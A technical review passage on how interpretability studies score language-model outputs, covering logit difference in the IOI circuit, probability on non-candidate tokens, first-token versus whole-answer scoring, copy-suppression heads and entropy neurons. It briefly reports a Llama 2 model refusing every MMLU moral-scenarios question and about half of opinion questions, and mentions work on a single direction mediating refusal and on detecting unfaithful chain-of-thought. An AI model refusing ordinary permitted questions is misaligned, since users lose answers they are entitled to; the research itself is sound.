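Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, drew on Lipton's work to explain next-token predictions. They scored the words of the prompt, not the heads of the model, by how much each one favoured the predicted token over a chosen alternative, which they call the foil. One of their three methods erases a word *i* by replacing its vector with zeros:

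score(i) = [q(target) − q(target without i)] − [q(foil) − q(foil without i)]

Here q is the model's score for a token. If q is a logit, the formula gives how much the logit difference falls when the word is removed. The other two methods estimate a word's influence from gradients and likewise subtract the foil's score from the target's.

For the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicted "barking". Ordinary explanations of such predictions usually gave most weight to the last word before the prediction. Here that word is "from", which accounts for the "-ing" ending and little else. When researchers asked why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", the important word was "dog", and when they asked why it predicted "barking" rather than "walking", the important word was "stop".

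To test this on a larger scale, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical choice, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". They marked the word that settles each choice ("Katherine") and scored each method on how high it ranked that word, with 1 meaning it always came first. For gender agreement, subtracting the foil raised one gradient method's score on GPT-2 from 0.48 to 0.81. For agreement between a noun and the "this" or "that" directly before it, another gradient method's score fell from 0.98 to 0.60. Ordinary explanations already tend to pick the preceding word, which is the right one in these sentences. With most methods, the contrast helped more when the deciding word was further from the word being predicted.

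They also grouped possible foils by the evidence that separated them from a given target. GPT-2 relied on related words such as "sheet" and "clicking" to favour "page" over other singular nouns, and on "a" to favour it over plural nouns. Names such as "James" helped it choose "he" over "she", and an earlier mention of a man's name also helped it choose "he" over that name. So the choice between a name and a pronoun can depend on different evidence from the choice between two people. These scores are for words in the prompt and don't identify the heads involved, but they suggest that an IOI circuit for "Mary" over "John" may not account for "Mary" over "her".

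In a user study, ten graduate students in machine learning saw a prompt and two possible next tokens, and guessed which one GPT-2 had favoured. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten word pairs, for a total of 4,000 answers. For each pair, the students saw either no explanation or one of four kinds, chosen at random. GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word in half of the examples, so that students couldn't do well just by picking the right one.

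| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | 74.50% | 48.25% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.00% | 78.25% | 49.75% | 62.12% |
| Gradient × input, with foil | 65.62% | 79.00% | 52.25% | 63.88% |
| Erasure | 63.12% | 79.00% | 47.25% | 46.50% |
| Erasure, with foil | 64.62% | 77.00% | 52.25% | 64.88% |

Adding the foil improved accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points with either method. Yin and Neubig estimated the same gain after adjusting for differences between students and word pairs, with a p-value of 0.050, the usual threshold for significance. The clearest effect was an 18-point rise in how useful students found the erasure explanations. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, students did little better than chance whatever they saw.

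The students also had to choose between only two tokens, the same two that the explanations contrasted. The study is modest evidence that contrastive explanations help people answer contrastive questions. It didn't test whether these explanations help people predict what GPT-2 would write when any token is possible.

### From a contrast to a whole behaviour

Wang and colleagues give the third step of the IOI algorithm as "Output the remaining name." To do that, a model has to score "Mary" above every other token, including "John", "the" and "them", but the logit difference compares "Mary" only with "John". It also leaves untested part of the first step, which picks out the names in the sentence. A circuit that boosted "store" as strongly as "Mary" would score just as well, although "store" isn't a name.

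Wang and colleagues have other evidence for the third step. Their copying test fed a name through each name mover head and ranked the result against the whole vocabulary, so it supports the claim that these heads also promote names over other tokens. But the test simulated a head that attends perfectly to one name, so it doesn't show how much of the 49% average probability of the right name comes from the name movers on real prompts, or what else contributes.

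Some of the rest may come from heads like the one Zhang and Nanda imagined. Of the eight backup name movers, two normally attend equally to both names and copy both. Such heads can make both names more likely while adding little to the difference between them.

Heads that separate "Mary" from "John" therefore explain how the model outputs "Mary" only if they also put "Mary" ahead of all other words. The argument for controlling for other circuits doesn't show that they do. If researchers exclude a head that boosts names because it isn't part of the task, they can't then present the remaining heads as the whole explanation of why the model outputs a name.

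A defender can reply that a narrow question is legitimate as long as the researchers state it. Nanda says that comparing two IOI prompts reveals nothing about how the model comes to look for a name, and adds, "This is by design!" The result covers only how the model identifies the right name, given that it is already doing the IOI task. Researchers can study the other circuits separately, with prompts and measures chosen for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* makes the related point that some explanations seem to depend on context only because their contrast class is left unstated.

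This reply is convincing for studies that state the contrast, such as Heimersheim and Janiak's work on Python docstrings. But a critic can answer that the contrast is often missing from titles and summaries, where most readers would look for it. The abstract of the IOI paper, for example, offers an explanation of how GPT-2 small "performs" the task, which the paper defines as "to predict the final token in the sentence to be the IO" (the indirect object). Wang and colleagues only later describe what they have explained as a high logit difference between the two names. The TransformerLens tutorial describes the task more carefully, counting the choice between an article, a pronoun and a name among "other components of the task".

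Yin and Neubig provide a milder case. They limit the benefit to contrastive predictions in their abstract, but when discussing their user study they write that the explanations help people "simulate model predictions more accurately". Two papers can't show how common this is, so the criticism is only a possible objection to the field as a whole. Both papers also describe their measures clearly enough for a careful reader to recover the contrast.

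Besch and Gerstenberg note that people rarely mention the foil, the alternative an explanation is meant to rule out, so listeners have to infer it from context. Their example is the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said he robbed banks because that is where the money is. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all. Someone who reads that a circuit explains how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification could make a similar mistake by taking every other word to be the foil. A more exact summary would say that the circuit explains how GPT-2 small comes to prefer the indirect object to the subject, given that it predicts one of the two.

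## How much of the model's behaviour lies outside the candidate tokens

GPT-2 small doesn't always continue an IOI prompt with one of the two names. Researchers can count how often it writes something else, or add up the probability it gives to other tokens even when the right name is the most likely. Both measurements cover only one position. Answering a question or refusing a request takes many tokens, and studies of such behaviours often score only the first.

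### The words GPT-2 small writes

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts. They had the model generate three tokens per prompt, taking the most probable one each time, and counted a success only if the first alphanumeric token was the indirect object's name. The model succeeded on 239 prompts (79.7%).

More than two thirds of the model's failures came from the 15% of prompts in which the object changing hands was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of these 45 prompts (93.3%), but on only 19 of the 255 prompts with other objects, such as a drink or a book (7.5%). The failure rate for "the keys" stayed high across five random draws of prompts, including this one, ranging from 75.0% to 93.3%.

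The audit's 79.7% and the original IOI study's 99.3% measure different things. The original study counted a result as correct if the right name ranked above the other name, while the audit required it to rank above every other word. If the right name is "Mary" and the model ranks "the" first, "Mary" second and "John" tenth, it ranks the names correctly but writes the wrong word. When the model's first token is a word, a success in the audit always implies a correct ranking of the two names.

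The audit also used different prompts, built from four sentence templates, 29 first names and eight objects, while the original study used fifteen templates and 100 names. Subtracting 79.7% from 99.3% therefore doesn't give the share of prompts on which a word other than the two names won. Nobody has reported whether the 99.3% ranking rate holds on the audit's prompts. If it does, the model prefers the wrong name on only about two of the 300, and a word other than the two names won in nearly all of the 61 failures.

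The audit also doesn't report which words the model wrote when it failed. "The" is a plausible guess, since "gave the keys to the" is an ordinary continuation. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi at first supposed that the word "keys" disrupted the circuit and made the model predict the wrong name. Their scoring can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because it counts "John", "the" and "them" as the same failure. They did release the model's decoded output for every prompt, so readers can count how often each word appears.

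They looked for a cause inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents the residual stream as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Of 24,576 features at layer 8, the one that best separated failures from successes has the public label "cryptographic keys". It was active on 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes, and almost inactive unless the prompt contained "the keys". Removing the feature's contribution didn't improve accuracy on the "keys" prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%, a change of one prompt. In the other four draws, different features best separated failures from successes. The feature seems to mark the word "keys", and the cause of the failures remains unknown.

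The three-step algorithm that the IOI study proposed does not use the object, so it predicts the same answer for a drink and for the keys. Either the object interferes with the choice between names, or it makes a third word more likely. Measuring the logit difference between the names on the same 45 prompts would help to decide which. A strongly positive difference would mean that the name circuit still works but a third word has a higher logit than either name.

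### Probability on other tokens

Counting written words misses cases where the right name wins but much of the probability goes elsewhere. The outside probability captures these. For each prompt, it is 1 minus the sum of the candidates' probabilities:

outside probability = 1 − P(Mary) − P(John)

On the milk-bottle prompt in the TransformerLens tutorial, tokens other than the two names have 25.4% of the probability. "The" has 4.7%, "them" about 4.1% and "his" about 2.7%, calculated from the published logits. The remaining 14%, roughly, is spread over the rest of the vocabulary. The audit would still count this prompt as a plain success because "Mary" wins easily.

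In the original IOI dataset, the right name has an average probability of 49%, so tokens other than the two candidate names get at most 51% on average. The exact figure depends on the wrong name's average probability, which the published averages don't give. For the greater-than task of Hanna and colleagues, the limit is lower, at 18.3% on average. An opening like "from the year 1732 to the year 17" nearly forces the model to write two more digits, while "gave a drink to" can continue with a name, a pronoun, an article or a possessive.

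Softmax already produces every probability needed, so a study could report, with almost no extra computation, the total probability that the full model and the circuit each assign to non-candidate tokens. The mass term of the KL divergence measures the gap between these two totals.

A high probability on tokens outside the candidates doesn't always mean the model is giving a different answer. If it writes "gave a drink to her", it may have identified Mary as the recipient and used a pronoun. Whether "her" is an error, an equally good answer or a separate behaviour depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

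### Earlier criticism from evaluation research

Researchers who evaluate language models ran into these problems before circuit studies became common. One standard grammar test uses minimal pairs, such as "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is", and checks whether the model gives the grammatical version a higher probability. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, argued that such tests confuse whether a model can conjugate any verb correctly in a given sentence with whether it correctly conjugates the verbs it is likely to produce.

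Newman and colleagues proposed two scores for how well models conjugate verbs. One weights all verbs equally, and the other weights them by how likely the model is to use them. Suppose the plural is correct, and a model gives "are" 30% and "is" 3%, but gives the rarer "sit" 0.01% and "sits" 0.03%. The correct form has 91% of the probability within the common pair and 25% within the rare one, so the equally weighted score is 58% and the model-weighted score is 91%. Newman and colleagues found that the usual tests overestimate how systematically models conjugate verbs, but that models do up to 40% better on the verbs they predict are likely in context. Both scores in this example ignore the 67% of the probability that goes to other words, so a model can score well on likely verbs even if it rarely chooses a verb.

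*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described how several wordings of one answer, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for the same probability. Suppose the correct answer is "computer", and a model gives "computer" 20%, "PC" 25% and "telephone" 30%. The two wordings for a computer together get 45%, but a test that compares only "computer" with "telephone" counts the model as wrong. Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each option's probability given the question by its probability in the same kind of task without the question. The correction improved the accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 models on several multiple-choice datasets.

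A circuit search can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a component moves 10 percentage points of probability from "PC" to "computer". The logit difference between "computer" and "telephone" rises from −0.41 to 0, so the component appears to help the model choose the right object, although it only changes the word used for that object.

Summing over acceptable answers is a partial remedy. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) uses this approach in a task where the model completes phrases like "roses, and other" with a category. The metric adds up the probabilities of all the valid categories on a list and subtracts the total for the categories that fit the comparison prompt. Moving probability between two valid answers on the list therefore doesn't change the result.

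Another remedy is to list the options in the prompt and have the model choose a letter. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) found that showing models the options raises the probability they give to those options. When little probability falls outside the candidates, a comparison between them is more representative of the model's output, but the model may still choose the wrong one.

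*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examines how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, gets from the text of the correct option in a multiple-choice question to its letter. The usual methods still identified a small set of attention heads and MLPs that directly affect the output, but the attempt to work out what the heads promoting the correct letter represent had mixed results. Each option has just one letter, so different wordings of the same answer no longer compete. However, the explanation covers only a choice among A, B, C and D, and a model rarely answers with a bare letter outside a test setting.

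### One token for a longer answer

Many answers are longer than one token. The usual solution is to score the first token and treat it as the whole answer, as *Beyond Patching* does with long country names. Kisako and colleagues do the same in their main experiments. In one of their tasks, the model has to say which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. The answer is "2 * 5", but they score only the "2".

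Scoring an answer by its first token works if that token identifies the answer. *Beyond Patching* and similar studies can check this for a fixed list of candidates. *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (2025) uses the first token to approximate a whole label only when no two labels share a first token. "New York" and "New Delhi" begin with the same token, so their first-token logit difference is zero whatever information the model has about either city.

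Even when the two candidate answers start differently, other answers can start the same way as one of them. In the arithmetic example, the answer to "6 + 2 * 5" is "2 * 5" and the answer to the comparison prompt, "6 * 2 + 5", is "6 * 2", so the measure compares "2" with "6". A model that reads "6 + 2 * 5" from left to right would wrongly answer "6 + 2", which also begins with "6". The score therefore can't distinguish this mistake from a preference for the comparison answer. It also can't show whether a model that begins with "2" goes on to write "* 5".

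Sometimes the first token isn't part of the answer. In a mathematics solution that ends "The answer is 9", some tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) make the space before the 9 a separate token. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* how much this can distort a result. They disturbed either the early or the late layers of several models and measured the loss of accuracy on mathematics solutions and on encyclopedia articles. At first, the early layers seemed to matter more for mathematics.

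In Qwen2.5-7B, the overall contrast was +0.025, but it was +0.518 for spaces and other blank tokens and negative for every other type of token. Without the blank tokens, the overall contrast was −0.025, and the sign also reversed in the other two models that Li and colleagues broke down in full. Blank tokens made up about 8% of the scored tokens in the mathematics solutions and 2.5% in the articles. The size of the distortion may not carry over to circuit studies, because the experiment used an unusual setting in which the model had to predict a token three positions past the text it could see. In a comparison setting with ordinary next-token prediction, blank tokens had only a small effect. Checking for the distortion is still easy, because it only requires reading the scored tokens.

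In other studies, one token stands for an action. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) looks for the parts of a model that lead it to cite a source. It measures the logit of "[", which opens a citation, minus the logit of a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. The analysis keeps only examples in which the two runs have clear and opposite top choices, so the two tokens fairly summarise the model's immediate options. But this excludes sentences that might have continued in some other way, and the measure doesn't depend on which source the model cites after the bracket.

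Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, need a representative token for each sentence of a model's written reasoning. They select tokens that the model was uncertain about and whose replacement changes what follows, then trace the sentence from the last one selected. This is less arbitrary than always using the first token, but the trace still starts from one prediction in the sentence.

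### Opening words and refusals

Refusal is a behaviour that researchers often want to explain and that takes a whole response to carry out. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used a shortcut to estimate it. They chose a few tokens that often open a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot", and added up their probabilities to get a total *r*. Their score was the log-odds:

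refusal score = ln [*r* / (1 − *r*)]

This score compares the chosen openings with the entire rest of the vocabulary, so the probability of other tokens doesn't cancel at this position as it would in a logit difference between two tokens. If an unrelated word becomes more likely, *r* falls and so does the score.

The score doesn't measure how the response continues. "I" also opens "I'd be happy to help", and a refusal can begin with "Unfortunately" or follow a polite first sentence. Arditi and colleagues used the score to screen prompts and to compare many possible interventions quickly, then evaluated the intervention they chose on written responses. This was sensible, because a study that relied on the score alone would have evidence only about opening words.

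### When the first token and the written answer disagree

*Look at the Text* (2024) explains that ranking the answer options by first-token probability was the practical choice for early models such as GPT-3, which followed instructions so poorly that their free answers were hard to interpret. Developers later trained models to hold conversations. Such a model may open with "Sure" or decline to answer, and the ranking of A, B, C and D then compares tokens it was unlikely to write first.

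In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often this matters. They gave six chat models multiple-choice questions and recorded two answers to each: the option letter with the highest first-token probability, and the option chosen in the full written response. They asked every question ten times with the options in different orders. To read the written answers to opinion questions, they trained a classifier that agreed with human labels 99% of the time.

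On 414 questions about public issues, the option the model ranked first differed from its written answer in as many as 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model. The rate for the largest was 13.3%. Telling the model to start with a single letter generally reduced the disagreement but didn't remove it. Showing it an example that ended "Answer: C" often increased the disagreement. With that example, the largest Llama 2 model ranked C first about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% with the instruction alone. Its written answers with the example were much more evenly spread.

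The models also disagreed with themselves on MMLU, a set of exam questions with known answers:

| Model | Questions where the two answers differ | Accuracy of written answer | Accuracy of first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
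| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

Overall accuracy can hide much of the disagreement between the two methods. For Mistral 7B v0.1, their accuracy differs by only 0.8 percentage points, but they give different answers to 15.1% of the questions. A circuit study works with individual prompts, so in those cases it would explain an answer other than the one the model writes. *Look at the Text* also reports that written answers generally score higher on MMLU than first-token choices.

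Refusals account for a large part of the gap on sensitive questions. The smallest Llama 2 model refused 51.4% of the opinion questions, counting both explicit choices of a "Refused" option and responses that declined to answer. It also refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section. Ranking the answer letters by probability still produced an answer each time, because one letter always ranks highest, however small its probability.

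All six models date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Larger models in the study were more consistent, and newer ones may be more consistent still. But the underlying problem doesn't depend on the models' age. If a model writes a paragraph of reasoning before it answers, the position right after the question is the wrong place to look for the answer.

### Scoring the whole answer

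A model's probability for a complete answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Researchers usually add the logarithms instead. For an answer *a* with tokens a₁, a₂ and so on:

S(*a*) = ln P(a₁) + ln P(a₂, given a₁) + ln P(a₃, given a₁ and a₂) + …

Researchers can score a whole answer by teacher forcing, which means feeding the answer to the model one token at a time and recording the probability of each next token, whether or not the model would have chosen it. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) combines this with activation patching in models that read values off bar charts. The study scores the right answer for the original chart and the right answer for an altered one by summing the log probabilities of each answer's tokens, and calls the difference between the two scores the margin. It then divides the patch's change to the margin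 by the difference between the two charts' margins. This is the normalised logit difference with summed log probabilities in place of single logits.

Suppose we compare a model's chances of answering 27 and 18, which it writes one digit at a time. It gives "2" a probability of 40% and "1" a probability of 20%, so the first digit favours 27 by a log-probability margin of ln 2, or 0.69. But many other numbers begin with 2, so "7" might have only a 30% chance after "2", while "8" has a 90% chance after "1". The complete answers then have probabilities of 12% for 27 and 18% for 18, a margin of −0.41. A circuit that explains the first digit would explain a preference for 27, even though the model is more likely to answer 18.

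Scoring more tokens also means that the softmax sum Z no longer cancels at every position. At the first position, both answers have the same context, so Z cancels, as it does for "Mary" and "John". At the second position, one answer follows "2" and the other follows "1", so each has its own Z and the two don't cancel. If a patch makes the model more likely to stop after "2", or to write some other digit there, the margin falls. The probability of tokens outside the answers therefore affects the score only after the position where the answers first differ.

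Kisako and colleagues, who were studying whether models use the same connections for language and arithmetic, tested whether this mattered for circuits they had already found. For each of ten tasks, they had found a circuit by scoring the first answer token, then measured how well it worked on the other tasks. For four tasks with longer answers, they repeated the measurement in Qwen3-8B using the correct answer's average log probability per token minus the comparison answer's.

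Three of the tasks showed broadly similar patterns under both measures. The exception was choosing which part of an expression to calculate first. By the first-token measure, circuits for subject-verb agreement, pronoun gender and word categories, which have nothing to do with arithmetic, reached a surprisingly high 54% to 61% of the score of the task's own circuit. Their scores fell when the measure covered the whole answer. Kisako and colleagues suggest that writing the full expression may be harder than starting it. If so, the first-token score measured something easier than the task. The researchers only re-scored the old circuits, so the comparison doesn't show whether a search based on whole answers would find different ones.

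Summing over tokens penalises long answers, because every further token adds a negative number. Averaging per token removes that penalty. But if one answer has two tokens and the other three, the shared Z at the first position gets a weight of a half in one average and a third in the other, so it doesn't cancel even at that position.

Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, found that averaging can also produce a correlation from length alone. The study tests a proposed link between animals and numbers in language models. If telling a model that it loves owls makes it more likely to write a certain number, telling it that it loves that number should make it more likely to name owls. Qwen3 models write numbers digit by digit, so Velmurugan compared several ways to score a number.

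| Scoring of the numbers | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit numbers, first digit only | +0.024 | +0.021 |
| Three-digit numbers, all digits | −0.050 | −0.048 |
| One to three digits, summed | −0.098 | −0.162 |
| One to three digits, averaged per token | +0.097 | +0.233 |
| As above, adjusted for number of digits | −0.049 | −0.032 |

The figures are correlations between the two directions of influence. Scoring all three digits instead of only the first changes the sign, but these correlations are close to zero, and for the smaller model the uncertainty range of the full score includes zero. Averaging per token has a much larger effect, creating a positive correlation of up to 0.233 that disappears when the analysis compares numbers only with others of the same length. Short and long numbers differ as groups on both scores, so pooling them makes this difference look like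 a link between particular numbers and animals. Circuit studies that compare answers of unequal length could have the same problem. Kisako and colleagues match the lengths of their prompts, but the answers they compare can still differ in length.

A study can also measure a response without subtracting a comparison answer. *DeltaTrace* (2026) adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in a stored response, which may include the model's reasoning, its answer and the end-of-text marker. It then masks parts of the prompt and divides the whole resulting change in the sum among the masked tokens. Like the word scores of Yin and Neubig, this explains a response by the words of the prompt and identifies no heads or MLPs, but it covers the whole response. Because nothing is subtracted, Z doesn't cancel at any position, and the sum falls whenever probability moves away from the stored tokens,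 whichever tokens gain it.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, extends the KL divergence to several tokens for use in circuit discovery, and remarks that almost all earlier work in the field dealt with single-token outputs. Let P be the normal model and Q the model after an intervention. Sun's "next-token" measure follows the expected answer and adds up the divergence at each step:

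D(P ‖ Q) at the first token + D(P ‖ Q) at the second token, given the expected first token + …

Every term in the measure covers the full vocabulary, so a change to any token at these positions counts. The weakness is that the measure follows only the expected answer. If that answer is "27" but the model would probably have opened with "The", the measure covers the model's behaviour after "2" but not after "The".

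The "joint" measure removes this restriction by comparing the probabilities of all possible sequences. For two tokens, it equals the divergence at the first token plus the average divergence at the second, taken over every possible first token and weighted by the model's probability for each. This is the chain rule for KL divergence again, applied to positions in a text instead of groups of tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences, so any practical calculation has to use sampling or another approximation.

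Sun used the less compute-intensive measure to study addition in Gemma 2 2B, scoring the importance of each connection and comparing the scores across 64 combinations of number lengths. The model relied on noticeably different connections when the longer number came first than when it came second. Its accuracy, judged on the complete written answer, also differed between the two orders, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. This correlation connects a circuit measurement with what the model wrote, but it doesn't prove that the difference in circuits caused the errors.

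Most of these methods still need someone to supply the answer to score. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) uses the model's own answers instead, on the grounds that a correct answer the model rarely gives would point to a circuit it rarely uses. The study gives a model a sum such as "44 + 22 =" and its counterpart "44 − 22 =", records its answer to each, and looks for the units that make it favour one of those answers over the other. Applied to the "keys" prompts, this rule would make the candidate whatever word GPT-2 small wrote. But the study discards pairs in which the model gives the same answer to both versions. If GPT-2 small continued both a "keys" prompt and its comparison prompt with "the", the pair would be discarded and the cause of that "the" would remain unexamined.

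## Components that the measurement hides or misreads

Some components of GPT-2 small give probability to "the" and "them", and some make a name likely after "gave a drink to". A circuit study can miss these components even if it tests every component in the model. Sometimes a component changes the output, but the change cancels in the logit difference or looks like a different kind of change. A measure that covers more of the output can then reveal it. But if a component does the same thing on the normal and comparison prompts, patching it changes nothing, so no measure of the output can reveal it.

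### Heads that raise both names

Two backup name movers in the IOI circuit, 10.2 and 11.9, copy both names, so they resemble the name-boosting head Zhang and Nanda imagined. In Wang and colleagues' minimality test, which adds a head back to a circuit with several others removed, 10.2 raised the logit difference between the two names by 0.16 and 11.9 by only 0.04, about 1% of the full model's 3.56. These scores don't measure how much either head raises both names above other words.

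The table below applies three invented changes to the hypothetical prompt from earlier, on which "Mary" has 49% of the probability.

| Change to the logits | Logit difference | "Mary" | "John" | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56 | 49.0% | 1.4% | 49.6% |
| "Mary" +2, "John" +2 | 3.56 | 85.8% | 2.4% | 11.8% |
| "Mary" +2, "John" +3 | 2.56 | 82.3% | 6.4% | 11.3% |
| "Mary" −1 | 2.56 | 26.1% | 2.0% | 71.9% |

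A head that adds 2 to both names' logits removes more than three quarters of the other tokens' probability without changing the logit difference. The measure is misleading in the last two rows, where both changes lower the difference by 1, but one makes "Mary" far more likely and the other nearly halves its probability. Wang and colleagues describe a head, 11.2, that attends more to the subject than to the indirect object and writes mainly the subject's name. If it also raises the logit of the indirect object's name, it could make the right answer more likely and still get a negative score.

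Adding a third candidate helps a little. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied the IOI task in Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints from throughout training. For a period early in training, these models tend to score the repeated name above the right one. At the low point for the 160-million-parameter model, the right name scores higher on only 31.7% of prompts. But the model gives the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the right name 1.2%, so the logit difference at this stage describes how the model divides less than 4% of its probability.

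Dahiya and Blondin identified heads that copy the repeated name and replaced their outputs with averages. This raised the logit difference in all four models they tested, by 0.18 to 0.80. Since the difference can rise just because the repeated name falls, they also computed a stricter score that includes a name absent from the prompt:

margin = z(right name) − the larger of z(repeated name) and z(absent name)

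The margin rose in all four models as well, but the 95% interval excluded zero in only two. There is therefore stronger evidence that the copying heads lower the right name relative to the repeated one than relative to names in general. Even this margin compares names only with other names, so a head that raised every first name equally would still have no effect on it.

### Negative heads and copy suppression

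The negative heads of the IOI circuit, 10.7 and 11.10, affect the logit difference, but it describes their effect poorly. Suppose a negative head lowers the logit of "Mary" by 1, as in the last row of the table. The probability of "Mary" falls by 22.9 percentage points, of which "John" gains 0.6 and all other tokens gain 22.3. The logit difference makes this look like a shift from "Mary" towards "John".

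*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes the behavior of head 10.7 on ordinary text in three steps. First, earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, such as "love" after "All's fair in love and". Head 10.7 then attends back to the earlier "love". Finally, it lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war" and every other token.

To check this against real text, they looked at the 5% of predictions where the head most reduced the model's loss. These accounted for half of the head's total benefit. In a sample of them, 80% met three conditions: the model was already predicting a token from the context, the head attended strongly to that token, and the token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

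McDougall and colleagues also tested the head's weights. When they fed single tokens through its output matrices, the input token was among the ten tokens the head lowered most for 84.7% of the vocabulary. When they used the vector for a predicted token as the query, the head's best match was the same token for 95.7% of the vocabulary. They warn that the second test doesn't fully represent how the head attends on real prompts.

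Their main result comes from an ablation that leaves only copy suppression in place. They split the head's output into the contributions from each earlier token. From each contribution, they kept only the part that directly lowers that token's own logit, and they did this only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They replaced everything else with averages and compared the result with ablating the head's whole direct effect:

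share explained = 1 − D(model ‖ copy suppression only) / D(model ‖ head ablated)

Here D is the KL divergence averaged over ordinary web text. Copy suppression alone preserved 76.9% of the head's effect. This claim is much broader than one about two names because it covers the full vocabulary and many kinds of web text. Almost a quarter of the effect is still unexplained, and McDougall and colleagues don't say exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

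The IOI task makes a generally useful head look harmful because the right answer is always a name that has already appeared. The name movers usually copy that name correctly, so a head that suppresses their prediction lowers the score. In ordinary text, many predicted copies are wrong. In one of McDougall and colleagues' examples, the model tends to predict another "Adobe" after "easy-to-guess Adobe", and the head helps it predict "passwords" instead.

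The sign of a head's score can also depend on which name's logit it lowers. In the fully trained Pythia models, Dahiya and Blondin found a head that raises the logit difference by lowering the repeated name's logit. At the low point in the 160M model's training, this head gave the repeated mention less than 1% of its attention and had almost no direct effect on the name's logit. Transplanting the head's fully trained weights into the early checkpoint produced 35% to 68% of the model's eventual improvement, depending on model size.

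This order of events fits one of three theories that McDougall and colleagues offer for why negative heads form, which is that models first learn to copy too freely and other heads then learn to correct this. Their other two theories are that the heads reduce overconfidence, or that they compensate for the model using the same matrix to read tokens in and write them out. In support of the overconfidence theory, head 10.7 stood out among GPT-2 small's heads for making the output less certain. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) gives a reason not to generalise too quickly. In the small sorting model it examines, the copy-suppressing heads run in parallel with the copying heads and can't read their output, so they can't be responding to errors in it.

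Negative heads also complicate the scoring of circuits. In Wang and colleagues' minimality results, removing head 10.7 from the circuit raises its logit difference from about 3.10 to 3.27, and removing 11.10 raises it to 3.13. Removing both raises it to 4.07, which is 114% of the full model's score. Copy suppression explains why the joint effect is so much larger. Once 10.7 has suppressed a token, the model predicts it less strongly, so 11.10 suppresses it less. Ablating 10.7 therefore makes 11.10 suppress the token more, which offsets part of the ablation's effect.

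The same process makes the name movers look less important than they are, because when ablation stops them from promoting "Mary", the negative heads stop suppressing it. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the model's recovery from this ablation to the two negative heads. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a circuit with only half the helpful components and none of the negative ones can appear to recover the model's full performance, and they call this an unsolved problem.

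### Neurons that change the model's confidence

A neuron is one entry in an MLP's hidden layer, and it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied two kinds of final-layer neuron that change how confident a model is. They measured confidence by the entropy of the model's output, which is lower when the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens.

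Entropy neurons have unusually large output weights and scale down all the logits together through the final layer norm. In GPT-2 small, they write almost entirely to the dozen or so of the residual stream's 768 directions that have hardly any direct effect on the logits.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this by ablating each neuron twice, once normally and once with the layer norm's divisor held fixed. For random neurons, the change in loss was about the same both times. For entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, holding the divisor fixed removed around 80% of the effect. In Pythia and Gemma it removed only 30% to 40%, so much of the effect in those models must come from another mechanism.

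Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) provide a separate check in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the divisor in GPT-2 models with a constant and fine-tuned the models to work without the normal rescaling. The models performed nearly as well as before, and the entropy neurons became inactive, as expected if they act through the divisor.

Whether such a neuron can change which name the model prefers depends on the layer norm's bias. Let D be the difference between two logits, and let c be the constant that the bias contributes to it. If an entropy neuron multiplies the divisor by k and has no direct effect on either logit, the new difference is

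D′ = c + (D − c) / k

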